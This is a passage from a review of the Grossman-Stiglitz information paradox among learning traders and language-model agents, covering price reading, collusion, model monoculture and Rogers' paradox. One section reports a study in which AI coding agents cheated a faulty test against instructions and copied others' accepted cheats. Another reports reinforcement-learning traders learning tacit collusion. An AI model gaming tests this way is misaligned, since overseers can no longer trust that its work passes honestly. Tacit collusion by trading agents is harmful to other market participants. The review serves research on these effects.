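In Goldbaum's market, the share of traders doing research settled, but the price stayed noisy because learning to read the price and switching between research and free-riding interfere with each other. Free-riders who read the price correctly earn more than researchers, so traders give up research until too little remains for anyone to keep reading the price correctly. If free-riders never learn and always overreact to the price by the same amount, this conflict disappears, and the share doing research settles where both groups earn the same.

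The market was still unstable in a version of the model where every trader receives a private signal and learns how to combine it with the price. In about 79% of simulations, the price grew without limit. In another 12%, it stayed bounded but alternated between calm and volatile periods. In the remaining 9%, traders were betting against price movements when the simulation ended, though a longer run suggested that this was temporary. The paradox arises even though nobody has to choose between research and free-riding. If traders learned to read the price perfectly, they would ignore their own signals, and the price would then contain no information.

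Traders who recognise their own uncertainty can limit how far errors grow and help to steady a market, even if they misread the price. In Goldbaum and Panchenko's market, suppose free-riders react 25% too strongly to the price. If they believe their forecasts are as reliable as those of informed traders, more than 20% of traders must be informed for the market to have a sensible price. With fewer, a higher price would increase total demand instead of reducing it. If free-riders correctly allow for their larger errors, they trade less when the price is unreliable, and any positive share of informed traders is enough.

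### Do people behave differently?

In laboratory research by Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2017), summarised in Macrosynergy's *Information inefficiency in market experiments*, human traders also spent less on information when they saw others buying it. Those who spent heavily could earn higher trading profits and still do worse overall after paying for the information. Macrosynergy concludes that such markets can never become fully efficient.

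This is the negative feedback in the Grossman-Stiglitz model, but the traders respond to how much others are spending, which the simulated agents in this section cannot see. They can react sooner because they don't have to wait for their own profits to fall. But if they all react to the same figures at once, they could still overshoot, as the twenty payers at the harbour did.

Having some information is not always better than having none. In an experiment by Huber (2007), which Pastushkov cites, traders received information at different times. Those who received it first did best, but those in the middle did worse than those who received it last. If this also holds when traders buy information, a slightly better signal could leave a buyer worse off even before subtracting its cost.

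| Market | Learning rule | Free option | Measure of stability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Compare last round's forecast errors | Forecast from old value and prices | Volatility | Doubles when 30% of traders can switch, but is lower when more of them pay |
| Pastushkov, earlier model | Upper confidence bound | Extrapolate past payoffs | Mispricing | Low at small positive costs, 0.8% at costs of 4 or more |
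| Pastushkov, later model | Upper confidence bound with ten strategies | Extrapolate past payoffs | Mispricing | Higher than in the earlier model at low costs, mostly lower at high costs |
| Diks and Dindo | Replicator dynamics with experimentation | Infer the dividend from the price | Whether the price converges to value | Cycles unless enough agents experiment |
| Goldbaum | Replicator dynamics and regression | Read the price (research is also free) | Share doing research and pricing error | Share settles, price stays noisy |
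| Goldbaum and Panchenko | Two switching rules, with regression | Read the price | Pricing error | Persists under one rule and disappears under the other |
| Human traders, in Macrosynergy | Own judgement | Trade without buying information | Spending on information | Falls when others are seen to spend more |

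## Can learned agents read the information in a price?

In the 1980 model, free-riders know how the price relates to value. Agents that have to learn this relation from data may misread the price, which makes paying for the signal more attractive.

### Traders that keep only the strongest links

Ellis, Piccione and Zhang (2026), in *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning*, worked out what happens when traders learn the relation with a simple algorithm, the Chow-Liu tree. The algorithm measures how closely each pair of variables is related, then links pairs, strongest first, skipping any link that would close a loop. With three variables, it keeps the two strongest links and treats the two variables without a direct link as related only through the third.

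The market has several groups of traders. Each group sees its own signal, which is the asset's value plus an independent error, and pays nothing for it. Everyone sees the price, and supply is random. Each trader runs the algorithm on a long record of three variables: the value, the trader's own signal and the price. What the trader does next depends on which link the algorithm drops:

- Without the link between signal and value, the trader forecasts from the price alone.
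- Without the link between price and value, the trader forecasts from the signal alone.
- Without the link between signal and price, the trader uses both but treats them as independent evidence. This counts the signal's error twice, because the price already contains some of it.

Suppose the price combined all the signals almost perfectly. It would be more closely related to the value than any single signal is. It would also be more closely related to each signal than the value is, because the price contains part of that signal's error and the value doesn't. The link between signal and value would be the weakest of the three, so the algorithm would drop it for every trader. But then nobody would trade on a signal, so the price could not contain the signals.

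In equilibrium, the price has to be just inaccurate enough for some traders to keep using their signals. Ellis and colleagues proved that with two or more groups, the price is always less accurate than it would be with rational traders, and that this gap does not shrink to zero as the noise vanishes.

They also solved the case of N groups with equally precise signals and equal risk aversion. Let σ_v² be the variance of the value and σ_e² the variance of each signal's error. If traders could pool all their signals, the squared correlation between their combined estimate and the value would be

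R = Nσ_v² / (Nσ_v² + σ_e²)

With rational traders, the squared correlation between price and value approaches R as noise vanishes. With Chow-Liu traders, it cannot exceed R² in the equilibrium that Ellis and colleagues describe, provided there are at least three groups and the signals are precise enough. The published theorem has the inequality reversed, but the proof gives an upper limit. For five groups with equal variances, the limit is 0.69 with Chow-Liu traders and 0.83 with rational traders. If informativeness is measured against the combined signals, the limit is R with Chow-Liu traders, or 0.83 in this example, and 1 with rational traders.

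The gap narrows as private information is spread over more groups. With 20 groups, informativeness can reach 0.95.

### Does the paradox dissolve?

Ellis and colleagues argue that it does. The price never reveals everything, so traders always have a reason to acquire information and process it.

Their market behaves much like the one in the 1980 model. In the five-group example, only about 0.4% of traders use their own signals if supply has a standard deviation of 0.01 and risk aversion is 1. Halving the noise halves that share and leaves the price just as informative. In the Grossman-Stiglitz market this happens because the signal is costly, but here signals are free and it happens because of the way the algorithm drops links.

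But free signals can't show how much traders would pay for a signal. In the same example, the utility formulas imply that a signal is worth about 0.048 to a trader who combines it correctly with the price. It is worth only about 0.023 to a trader who treats the two as independent, because that trader is overconfident and takes positions that are too large. The argument therefore supports buying signals that cost less than 0.023. The other 99.6% of traders ignore even free signals.

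The argument also depends on traders having different signals. If everyone who pays sees the same signal, as in the 1980 model, the price is just a noisy copy of it. The link between price and value is then the weakest, and an informed trader loses nothing by dropping it. An uninformed trader has only two variables to relate, so the algorithm makes no error there either, and the paradox returns in full.

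The algorithm also picks links by how well they fit the data, not by how much traders earn from using them. In this equilibrium, traders who use their signals earn more than those who rely on the price. If traders in the five-group example switched to whichever approach earned more, more of them would use their signals, and informativeness would rise to about 0.88. It is also unclear how retraining would produce the right mixture of traders. If everyone trained on the same long record, they would all drop the same link at once and could overshoot, like the twenty payers at the harbour.

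The price in this market may be less volatile, as well as less accurate, than it would be with rational traders. Ellis and colleagues state that it is more volatile, but their formulas imply the opposite in the five-group example. As noise vanishes, the variance of the price is 0.69 times that of the value, compared with 0.83 times when traders are rational.

### Would richer models do better?

In this market, a much simpler method, a regression of value on the signal and the price, would use both correctly with only two slopes. The gap comes from allowing only pairwise links, so it is not a general result about machine learning.

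The restriction is more realistic when a trader has many variables to consider. Finding the best network is computationally intractable once each variable may depend directly on two others, so any practical method has to approximate. Ellis and colleagues leave open whether the errors would persist in neural networks. They note that such models now have trillions of parameters, but that financial markets also generate trillions of prices.

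Neural networks can learn enough from a price to free-ride on it, at least in simulation. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) simulates traders who forecast an asset's payout from a private clue and the current price. In the simulation, 55% of traders also use a neural network's summary of public data, and they can use a small network or upgrade to a larger one. Upgrading improves their analysis of the public data but gives them no new signal.

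Upgrading was worth 0.0213 to a trader when nobody else in the group had upgraded and 0.0119, or 44% less, when everyone else had, because the price already conveyed part of the larger network's analysis. This is the negative feedback of the Grossman-Stiglitz model, with computing power in place of a signal. However, Shimao set the share of upgraded traders, so the simulation doesn't show whether that share would settle if agents could switch. He also gave the traders a formula in which the price enters the forecast with a fixed weight, so they had to learn the weight but not the form of the relation.

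The learned relation was still changing when the simulation ended. Shimao retrained the networks twelve times in nine markets, using the prices their own trading had produced, and none of the markets met his test for having settled. In a follow-up, full adoption of the larger network reduced the precision of the private information in the price by 6.75% before any retraining and by 8.47% after six rounds. Much of the extra loss came from traders who had not upgraded but had retrained on the new prices.

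Some evidence from real markets fits the same pattern. Using 58,807 quarterly observations of US companies, Shimao found that current market data, including the share price, reduced the error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60% but reduced the error of a richer forecast by only 0.14%. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) cites a study by Lopez-Lira and Tang in which GPT-4 could predict stock returns from company news, but less well as more people adopted language models.

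### Language models reading one another's trades

The experiment by Galanis is a harder test, because its three language-model traders had to work out what a price meant without a formula. They took turns trading on a question whose answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, and an automated market maker adjusted the price after every trade. The prompt specified which trader knew which signals and how far various trades would move the price. The experiment had four set-ups, and in theory rational traders would bring the price to the correct answer in all of them.

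Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams built from eight models. In April he ran another 576 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the truth.

| Set-up | The answer is yes if | Each trader sees | Median probability on the right answer, January | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
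|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | One signal | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are yes (one is no) | One signal | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes (and they are) | One signal | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes (all three are) | Two signals | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

The medium set-up requires little reading of the price, because the last trader sees the "no" and knows the answer immediately. In the hard set-up, the last trader has to recognise from two earlier price changes that both other traders saw a "yes".

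In the very hard set-up, the last trader has to learn from a price that did not move. Every trader sees two "yes" signals, so the first puts the probability at 0.5 and the second leaves it there. If the signal hidden from the third trader were a "no", the second trader could have worked out that the answer was yes and would have moved the price to 1. Because the price stayed at 0.5, the hidden signal must be a "yes", which makes the answer no. Few teams made this inference. Two-thirds of the April markets ended near 0.5, and 10% put a high probability on the wrong answer.

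Language models made a similar mistake when they judged a product by the queue for it. In simulations reported in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), one model's purchase rate at a given waiting time rose from 18.6% to 88.5% when informed customers might have been in the queue. That model could treat a queue as good news, but some models treated a short queue mainly as a chance to buy quickly, even when the absence of informed customers should have counted against the product. An agent at the harbour faces the same problem when it has to interpret a tally with no "closed" answers.

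Galanis found no detectable benefit from letting agents post comments, trade for more rounds or read a summary of results from earlier markets. More capable teams made fewer extreme errors in January, but their median market was no more accurate. All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Capability was profitable mainly when the other traders lacked it. Each extra point on an index of general capability was associated with about £14 more profit for the agent, but each extra point in its team's average was associated with £11 less. If all three traders improved by one point, each would gain only about £3. Like a signal, the ability to read a price is worth less when others have it too.

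### What is a signal worth to a language model?

The signals in Galanis's experiment were free, so the experiment can't show whether agents would pay for them. Agents also couldn't free-ride completely, because with three traders each signal was usually needed. But the final prices show how much information the agents left unused. The answer was still worth more in markets where they read the price less well. With this market maker, someone who learned the answer after the median very hard market had ended could have made about £69, compared with £31 in the median hard market and almost nothing in the median easy one.

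Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the value of information more directly, using copies of Claude Opus 4.8 that bet in a shared pool. The pool goes to the agents who bet on the right outcome, in proportion to how much they bet on it. In theory, the gap between two agents' rates of wealth growth equals the gap in how much they know. Based on the probabilities the agents stated, the two gaps matched to within 0.046 nats. For comparison, learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.693 nats of information.

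In a live version, three agents observed the same fact through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent with the perfect sensor held at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. In theory, the perfect sensor should multiply its owner's wealth by 1.38 each round, relative to the wealth of the agent whose sensor is wrong 10% of the time. An agent could therefore pay up to 28% of its wealth each round for the perfect sensor without falling behind that agent.

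In this pool, the advantage of a better sensor does not shrink as more agents get one. Agents bet before they see the current odds, so they cannot use the odds to free-ride on what others know. If agents could switch sensors under replicator dynamics, they would all end up with the better one if it cost less than this advantage, and none would if it cost more. The pool therefore lacks the feedback that keeps some agents paying for information and others free-riding in the Grossman-Stiglitz market.

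Results in such a pool can also mislead an agent about what its signal is worth. In some runs, two agents with identical signals ended with very different wealth, because one had bet everything on a losing outcome and could not recover.

No published experiment appears to have let language-model traders choose between buying a signal and reading it from a price. In the closest work, models can buy information but have no price from which to infer it. In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), language models with a fixed budget inspect pieces of information and buy the ones that help them answer a question. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends this by letting the buyer consult the market again about whether to buy.

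Agents may also buy information when they have no good reason to. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents often kept querying a tool after judging its results useless, and that stating the cost of a query in the prompt did not solve the problem. These were mostly small models working alone. If larger groups behave the same way, some agents would keep buying information by mistake, and such mistakes are what steadied the cobweb market.

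### When poor reading makes outcomes more accurate

Poor reading keeps information worth buying, but its effect on accuracy depends on whether agents can buy what they fail to infer.

In the running Grossman-Stiglitz example, suppose the signal costs 0.2 and supply averages zero. If free-riders read the price perfectly, 25% of agents pay for the signal and informativeness is 0.51. If free-riders instead learn nothing from the price and always expect the average return, they sell when good news raises the price and lose money to informed agents, so more of them switch to paying. The paying share settles at about 76%, which triples the population's spending on information, and informativeness rises to 0.90. The average squared error in agents' estimates of the signal falls from 0.37 to 0.24, even counting the free-riders who learn nothing.

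The share of agents who pay is also harder to destabilise. The critical learning rate is about 50 when free-riders ignore the price, compared with 16 when they read it perfectly. Extra payers make the price more informative, but free-riders who ignore it don't benefit, so the gain from paying falls more slowly.

This example assumes that free-riders underreact to the price. If they overreact, paying for information also becomes more attractive, but their trades can push the price away from value, as in Goldbaum and Panchenko's market.

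When each agent holds a different piece of information and none of it is for sale, reading the price poorly simply makes outcomes less accurate. The Chow-Liu traders and the language models in Galanis's markets were in this situation. In Galanis's very hard set-up, a trader that could have bought the one signal it lacked would not have needed to read the price.

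## What if agents collude, copy one another or share one model?

The Grossman-Stiglitz equilibrium depends on agents that decide independently, ignore their own effect on the price, and gain less from buying information as more of the others buy it. Learning agents can violate each condition. Copies of one model may all make the same choice, a few large traders may learn to hold back their orders, and buying information may become more attractive as more agents buy it.

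### Traders that learn to hold back

A trader large enough to move the price has a reason to trade less, because its orders push the price towards the asset's value and reduce its profit. Several such traders earn the most if they act as a cartel and all trade less.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two speculators who know an asset's value each round. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price. Another group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's average value and sells when it is above, without learning anything from the price. The speculators use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation.

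The speculators learned to hold back their trading without communicating. In the main low-noise market, their profits reached about 0.75 on a scale from 0 (the competitive profit) to 1 (the profit of a perfect cartel). Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. They colluded in one of two ways, depending on the market.

When there is little noise and many investors ignore information, the speculators learn a price-trigger strategy. They trade cautiously as long as the last price is close to what cautious trading would produce. If the price moves too far, both trade aggressively for about two rounds, which lowers everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding shocks to the noise traders' orders. A shock of 0.25% of a speculator's typical order had no effect, while shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off a similar response. When the speculators could not remember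 the last price, their extra profit disappeared.

The algorithms learn to trade cautiously without reasoning about punishment. They first learn to trade aggressively, which moves the price a lot and leaves both with low profits. They then lower their profit estimates for any order that leads to a large price move, until cautious trading after a modest move has the higher estimate.

When noise is high or few investors ignore information, the speculators hold back because of a learning bias. An aggressive order makes a large loss if noise traders happen to push the price the same way. The algorithm then stops using that order, so its low estimate of the order's profit is never corrected. After good luck, it keeps using the order, and later results correct the estimate. Aggressive orders have the most variable profits, so the algorithm abandons them most often. The speculators don't punish each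 other for trading more. When Dou and colleagues forced one to do so, the other didn't react, even though it lost money. The bias was small when the algorithms forgot past results very slowly. Some of Pastushkov's bandit traders also ended up investing cautiously.

Dou and colleagues report that collusion makes prices less informative, but the size of the loss depends on the measure. In their low-noise market, the equations imply that competition would move the price 67% of the way from the asset's average value to its true value. The learned strategies move it about 58% of the way, and a perfect cartel would move it 50%. An agent that knew about this restraint could correct for it, because collusion distorts the price much more than it hides the signal. The squared correlation between price and value is almost 1 with or without collusion in the low-noise market, and collusion lowers it only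 from about 0.91 to 0.88 in the high-noise market.

The speculators got their information for free, so any conclusion about whether agents would pay for it is an inference. Suppose a lone informed trader in this market would earn 100. Then n competing informed traders would earn 400/(n + 1)² each, and n members of a perfect cartel would earn 100/n each. If the signal costs 8, up to six competing traders or twelve cartel members could profitably buy it. But the six would move the price 86% of the way to the asset's value, and the twelve would move it only 50%. Collusion could therefore increase the number of agents who pay while making the price less accurate.

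However, a cartel of twelve may be hard to sustain. In the low-noise simulations, collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew beyond four. The algorithms also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, so agents that kept switching between paying and free-riding might never learn to collude.

Language models can reach the same profits by habit. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning in a similar market, again with free information. Qwen3-0.6B learned to set its order size equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In a market with a lot of noise, two copies earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would. But when Tran and Yu forced one copy to trade more, the other did not respond, and the model traded the same way when it was the only informed trader. Their formula implies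 that with half the noise, this habit would be more aggressive than competitive trading. The larger Qwen3-1.7B ended up close to competitive trading, as did GPT-5.5 without additional training.

In the noisy market, the habit reduces the price's informativeness from 0.67 to 0.50, according to the model's equations. A free-rider would then learn less from the price and have more reason to pay for the signal, though Tran and Yu did not test this.

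### One model, one choice

If all agents run the same deterministic program on the same inputs, they all make the same choice, so the share that pays is either 0% or 100%. In the running example, the equilibrium share is 46.9%, which such a population can never reach. Paying brings an agent a net gain of 0.247 when nobody else pays and a net loss of 0.071 when everybody does.

Suppose each agent keeps a running total of what paying would have gained or lost, and pays whenever the total is positive. All agents pay for three or four rounds, stop for one and start again. Everyone pays in about 78% of rounds, and informativeness averages 0.73, compared with 0.78 in equilibrium. The agents spend more on information than in equilibrium and get a less informative price. A lower learning rate does not stop the cycle, because it shrinks the gains and losses equally. Identical agents could settle under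 multiplicative weights only because each drew its own random number when it chose.

Identical agents may escape the paradox if they take their similarity into account. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) models agents that treat their own change of strategy as evidence that similar agents will make the same change. Exact copies then choose the strategy that is best if all of them follow it. At the harbour, all hundred agents would pay for the answer. They would do better than if nobody paid, but one purchase would have been enough. The argument applies only to very close copies, with the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

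Randomisation again allows some agents to pay for information while others don't. If each of a hundred agents independently pays with probability 46.9%, the share that pays will usually be within about five percentage points of the equilibrium.

Different histories can also lead agents to make different choices, but copies that start out the same and see the same results will keep making the same choice until something makes their histories differ. Once they diverge, the difference can last. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites work by Whitehead in which reinforcement learners playing the El Farol game split into those who always went to the bar and those who always stayed away.

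Assigned roles work if they specify what each agent should do. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical language-model agents had to choose different targets without communicating. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely output, they kept choosing the same one. Labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" did not help, because neither label was tied to a target. With costly information, an instruction such as "agents 1 to 47 pay" would make the right share of agents buy it, but the designer would have to know that share in advance and update it when the cost or the noise changed.

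### How alike are copies in practice?

Language models usually sample their answers at random, so copies of one model behave similarly but not identically. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured how similar their choices are in the minority game, a version of the El Farol game. Agents choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. In groups of eleven, the choices of any two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.25. For the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlation was close to zero. When all eleven agents were copies of the stronger model, the gap between the two sides had about 2.6 times the variance that coin flips would produce, and the agents lost more per round than eleven copies of the weaker model. The study was small, with one to three runs per setting.

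Even a modest correlation between agents' choices would make the share that pays unstable. If a hundred copies each paid with a probability of 46.9% and their choices had a correlation of 0.2, the share would typically be about 23 percentage points from equilibrium, compared with five if they chose independently. Adding more agents would barely reduce the 23-point gap. If the share were 24% in half the rounds and 70% in the others, informativeness would average 0.68 instead of 0.78.

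Giving each agent a private random number was only a partial remedy in Chong and colleagues' experiment. It reduced the correlation from 0.25 to 0.09 among six copies of the stronger model and from 0.24 to 0.01 between two, but had almost no effect among three. Few of the agents' choices followed the number.

Copies also struggle to differ when they have a direct incentive to. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of subjects open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Copies of the same language model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The copies matched less often at higher temperatures, or when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random. Telling them they were facing an identical copy made little difference.

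Some newer models can do better when copies must choose different actions. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of 13 models in one-shot games without communication. In the games that required different actions, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did much better. The experiment queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, so the stronger models may have used those numbers to assign roles.

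Copies also tend to be wrong about the same things. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running on the same model and 0.40 between forecasters running on different models. Ten forecasters sharing a model were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Agents like these would all need a costly signal on the same questions, and without it they would learn little from one another's guesses. Some of the correlation may reflect hard questions, though. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave.

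Market feedback may eventually break up this agreement. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market and found that language-model agents made nearly unanimous choices at first. Prices and capacities responded to those choices, so whether the agents kept agreeing depended on how the market was organised.

### When paying becomes more attractive as it spreads

Even independent agents can have trouble reaching a mix of buyers and non-buyers if the gain from buying information rises as more of them buy it. This can happen because information is expensive to discover but costs almost nothing to copy, so a seller with many customers can charge each of them less. Veldkamp (2006) used this in *Media Frenzies in Markets for Financial Information* to explain why traders may suddenly all buy information about the same asset.

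The running example shows how this works. Instead of a fixed cost of 0.1, suppose that producing the signal costs 0.04 per agent in the population and that the buyers share this cost equally. If everyone buys, each pays 0.04. If 10% buy, each pays 0.4, which is more than the signal is worth. The share then moves in the directions shown by the arrows:

nobody pays (0%) ← tipping point (14%) → stable share (63%) ← everybody pays (100%)

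When fewer than 14% of agents buy the signal, it costs each buyer too much, so buyers drop out and the cost rises further for those who remain. Just above 14%, the signal is worth buying, and each new buyer makes it cheaper for the rest. Above 63%, the market price reveals so much that additional buyers would lose money. The same market can therefore settle with 63% of agents buying the signal or with none.

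A small increase in cost can then cause a sudden collapse in the share of agents who pay. As the production cost rises from 0.04 to about 0.051 per agent, the stable share falls gradually from 63% to about 30%, and informativeness falls from 0.87 to 0.59. With any further increase, the stable share disappears and everyone stops paying. Lowering the cost back to 0.04 does not make agents start paying again, because a population with no payers is below the tipping point.

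Paying for information can also become more attractive if the price reveals less as more traders become informed. In the 1980 model, informed traders know only the signal, so the more of them there are, the easier it is to infer the signal from the price. *Complementarities, Multiplicity, and Supply Information* (Ganguli and Yang, 2009) also gives traders private information about the asset's supply. Their trades reflect both kinds of information, and other traders can't easily tell which one moved the price. In some equilibria, the price becomes a worse guide to value as more traders buy the signal, which makes the signal worth more to the rest.

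### Agents that copy what they see

Agents may also copy a choice because it is common or looks approved, even if it doesn't earn more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. After seeing a shared record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

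Many agents copied cheats that had not succeeded. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

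Vaid did not test whether agents copy one another's decisions to buy information. Buying information also differs from the cheat, which showed other agents how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, because an agent can buy a signal without seeing an example. But the results cast doubt on the assumption behind replicator dynamics that agents copy whatever earns more.

If popularity influences agents enough, it can create a tipping point even when paying for information becomes less rewarding as more agents do it. In the original example, with a fixed cost of 0.1, suppose agents imitate as before but also favour the more common choice. This preference is worth 0.15 when everyone makes the same choice and falls steadily to zero at an even split. The share of agents who pay then settles at about 35% if it starts below 61%, but rises to 100% if it starts above that, even though each agent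 would then gain 0.071 by stopping.

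## Does the argument hold for agents that query an oracle and share the answers?

The argument holds in part. When agents can either query an oracle or copy shared answers, there is an equilibrium fraction that query, and the population reaches it if agents switch slowly between the two. But copied answers go out of date, which makes the population easier to destabilise. At the equilibrium, agents do no better than they would without sharing.

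Most parts of the Grossman-Stiglitz market have a counterpart in such a system:

| Market | AI system |
|---|---|
| Signal that costs c | Query to an oracle, such as a stronger model, a human expert or an experiment |
| Price | Shared pool of answers, such as a message board or a model trained on past answers |
| Noise in supply | Answers in the pool that are wrong, garbled or out of date |
| Trading profit at others' expense | Usually nothing |

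The last row matters most because an informed trader's profit shrinks as other traders learn the same information, while an agent that knows whether the harbour is open loses nothing when ninety-nine others copy its answer. That holds unless the agents compete, as they did in Qian's betting pool.

Sharing answers changes the incentives in two ways. Traders reveal what they know by trading, whereas an agent with an answer has to post it and gains nothing by doing so. If posting takes any effort, agents may stop posting. Each query also helps everyone who copies the answer later, but the agent making the query has no reason to consider that benefit, so too few agents query the oracle. A market differs because some of an informed trader's gain is another trader's loss.

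### Copying in a changing world

A version of the paradox without prices comes from anthropology. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined a species whose members either learn from their environment at a cost or copy a random member of the previous generation. He was testing the belief that culture must benefit the species if natural selection produced the capacity for it. De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2020), in *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?*, note that the problem closely resembles the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox.

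His model fits AI agents easily. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. In each round, the right answer changes with probability s, and old answers never become right again. Agents that pay c are always right. The others copy what a random agent answered in the previous round, so they are right if that agent was right and nothing has changed since. If q is the accuracy of copying, then in a steady state

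q = (1 − s)[λ + (1 − λ)q]

which gives

q = (1 − s)λ / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − λ)]

With c = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the results are:

| Paying share λ | Accuracy of copying | Net gain from paying | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.474 | 0.326 | 0.506 |
| 0.25 | 0.692 | 0.108 | 0.719 |
| 0.444 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 0.675 | 0.859 | −0.059 | 0.819 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.800 |

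The share of agents that pay settles at 44.4%, where every agent earns 0.8, the same as if there were no pool and everyone paid. This result, known as Rogers' paradox, arises because an agent that pays earns 0.8 whatever the others do, and agents keep switching to copying until copying earns no more than that.

The average payoff is highest, at 0.82, when about two-thirds of agents query the oracle. In equilibrium it is 0.8, so free-riding lowers it only slightly in this example. The loss is much larger when answers stay right for longer. If s is 0.01, only 4% of agents query the oracle in equilibrium and the average payoff is still 0.8, whereas it would be 0.92 if 22% did.

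Free-riders copy answers that are right with probability 1 − c, so how much they can learn depends only on the cost, c. The rate of change, s, affects only how many agents must pay to maintain that accuracy. Halving s from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the share of agents who pay to 21% and leaves the accuracy of copied answers at 0.8, just as halving the noise left the price equally informative. If s is 0.2 or more, copied answers go out of date so quickly that every agent pays.

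### Why stale answers make the population less stable

The net gain from paying to query the oracle falls steadily as more agents pay, so slow switching leads to the equilibrium. Faster switching is riskier than in the market because the pool of shared answers takes time to reflect a change in what agents do. Suppose all agents have been paying and then all stop. Copied answers are right 90% of the time in the first round after that, 81% in the second and 73% in the third, so copying remains the better choice for two rounds after the last query.

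If the pool adjusted at once, agents using multiplicative weights would lose stability at a learning rate of 22.5. When it adjusts one round at a time, they lose stability at 11.25. The general formula for small deviations from equilibrium is

η = 1 / [c(1 − c)(1 − λ)]

which is always half the critical rate for a pool that adjusts at once.

At η = 20, the share of agents paying to query the oracle eventually swings between about 6% and 98% in a cycle of roughly eight rounds. The accuracy of copying ranges from 66% to 90%. Agents tend to copy when the pool is least accurate, and their average payoff is about 0.79, slightly less than it would be without the pool.

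A learning rate of 11.25 is quite high. An agent that pays 0.2 for an answer it could have copied would cut its odds of paying again by a factor of 9.5. But the critical rate is lower when the world changes slowly, because few agents pay then, so a few more payers change the pool a lot. With s = 0.01 the critical rate is 6.5, at which the same agent would cut its odds by a factor of 3.7, and the cycles near that rate last about 28 rounds.

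Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured stale answers in real language models. Le invented 2,000 people whose home cities changed and trained ten generations of a small model on text about them. In one set-up, 30% of each generation's training text stated current facts and the previous generation wrote the rest. When 40% of the facts changed each generation, models that started from their predecessor's weights gave an outdated city for 21% of people. The figure was 8% for models that restarted from the original weights and at most 3% for models trained only on current facts.

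When nothing changed, models that inherited weights got 65% of the facts right, compared with 19% for models that restarted. A pool with a long memory can therefore look excellent until the facts start to change. However, Le fixed the share of fresh text in these experiments, so they don't show whether agents would choose to supply it.

### An AI system that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) tested whether AI systems could solve the problem by making everyone's knowledge easy to copy. It simulated 1,000 people in a world that changed in 1% of rounds. People could learn for themselves, which worked about 63% of the time after allowing for the penalty the simulation attached to it, or copy either another person or an AI system. After each round, the AI's accuracy was reset to the population's average.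 People who had adapted to the current world were more likely to survive, and newcomers mostly inherited the survivors' way of learning.

Collective accuracy, the share of people who had adapted, was about 0.58 with or without the AI, even when copying the AI carried a smaller penalty or was more reliable than copying a person. This makes sense because consulting an AI that is as accurate as the average person is no better than copying someone at random.

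Collins and colleagues then changed how people used the AI and how it learned:

| Change | Effect on collective accuracy |
|---|---|
| People can't use the AI when they would expect to do better alone | None, but people rely on the AI much less |
| People learn for themselves if the AI's answer fails | Higher, though less so when the world changes fast |
| The AI updates less often | Little at first, then lower, especially when the world changes fast |
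| The AI learns directly from the world | Much higher if it usually succeeds, but lower if it often fails, unless people override it |
| Each use of the AI makes a person 10% worse at learning alone | Lower, unless people can also copy one another |

Choosing the better source in advance doesn't help the group, because people already switch between sources until both do equally well. The group does benefit when people learn after a failed copy, because the failure gives them information about the current world.

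In the last case, seven uses of the AI roughly halve a person's chance of learning successfully on their own. The population can then get stuck at low accuracy, but it recovered in a simulation that phased the AI out.

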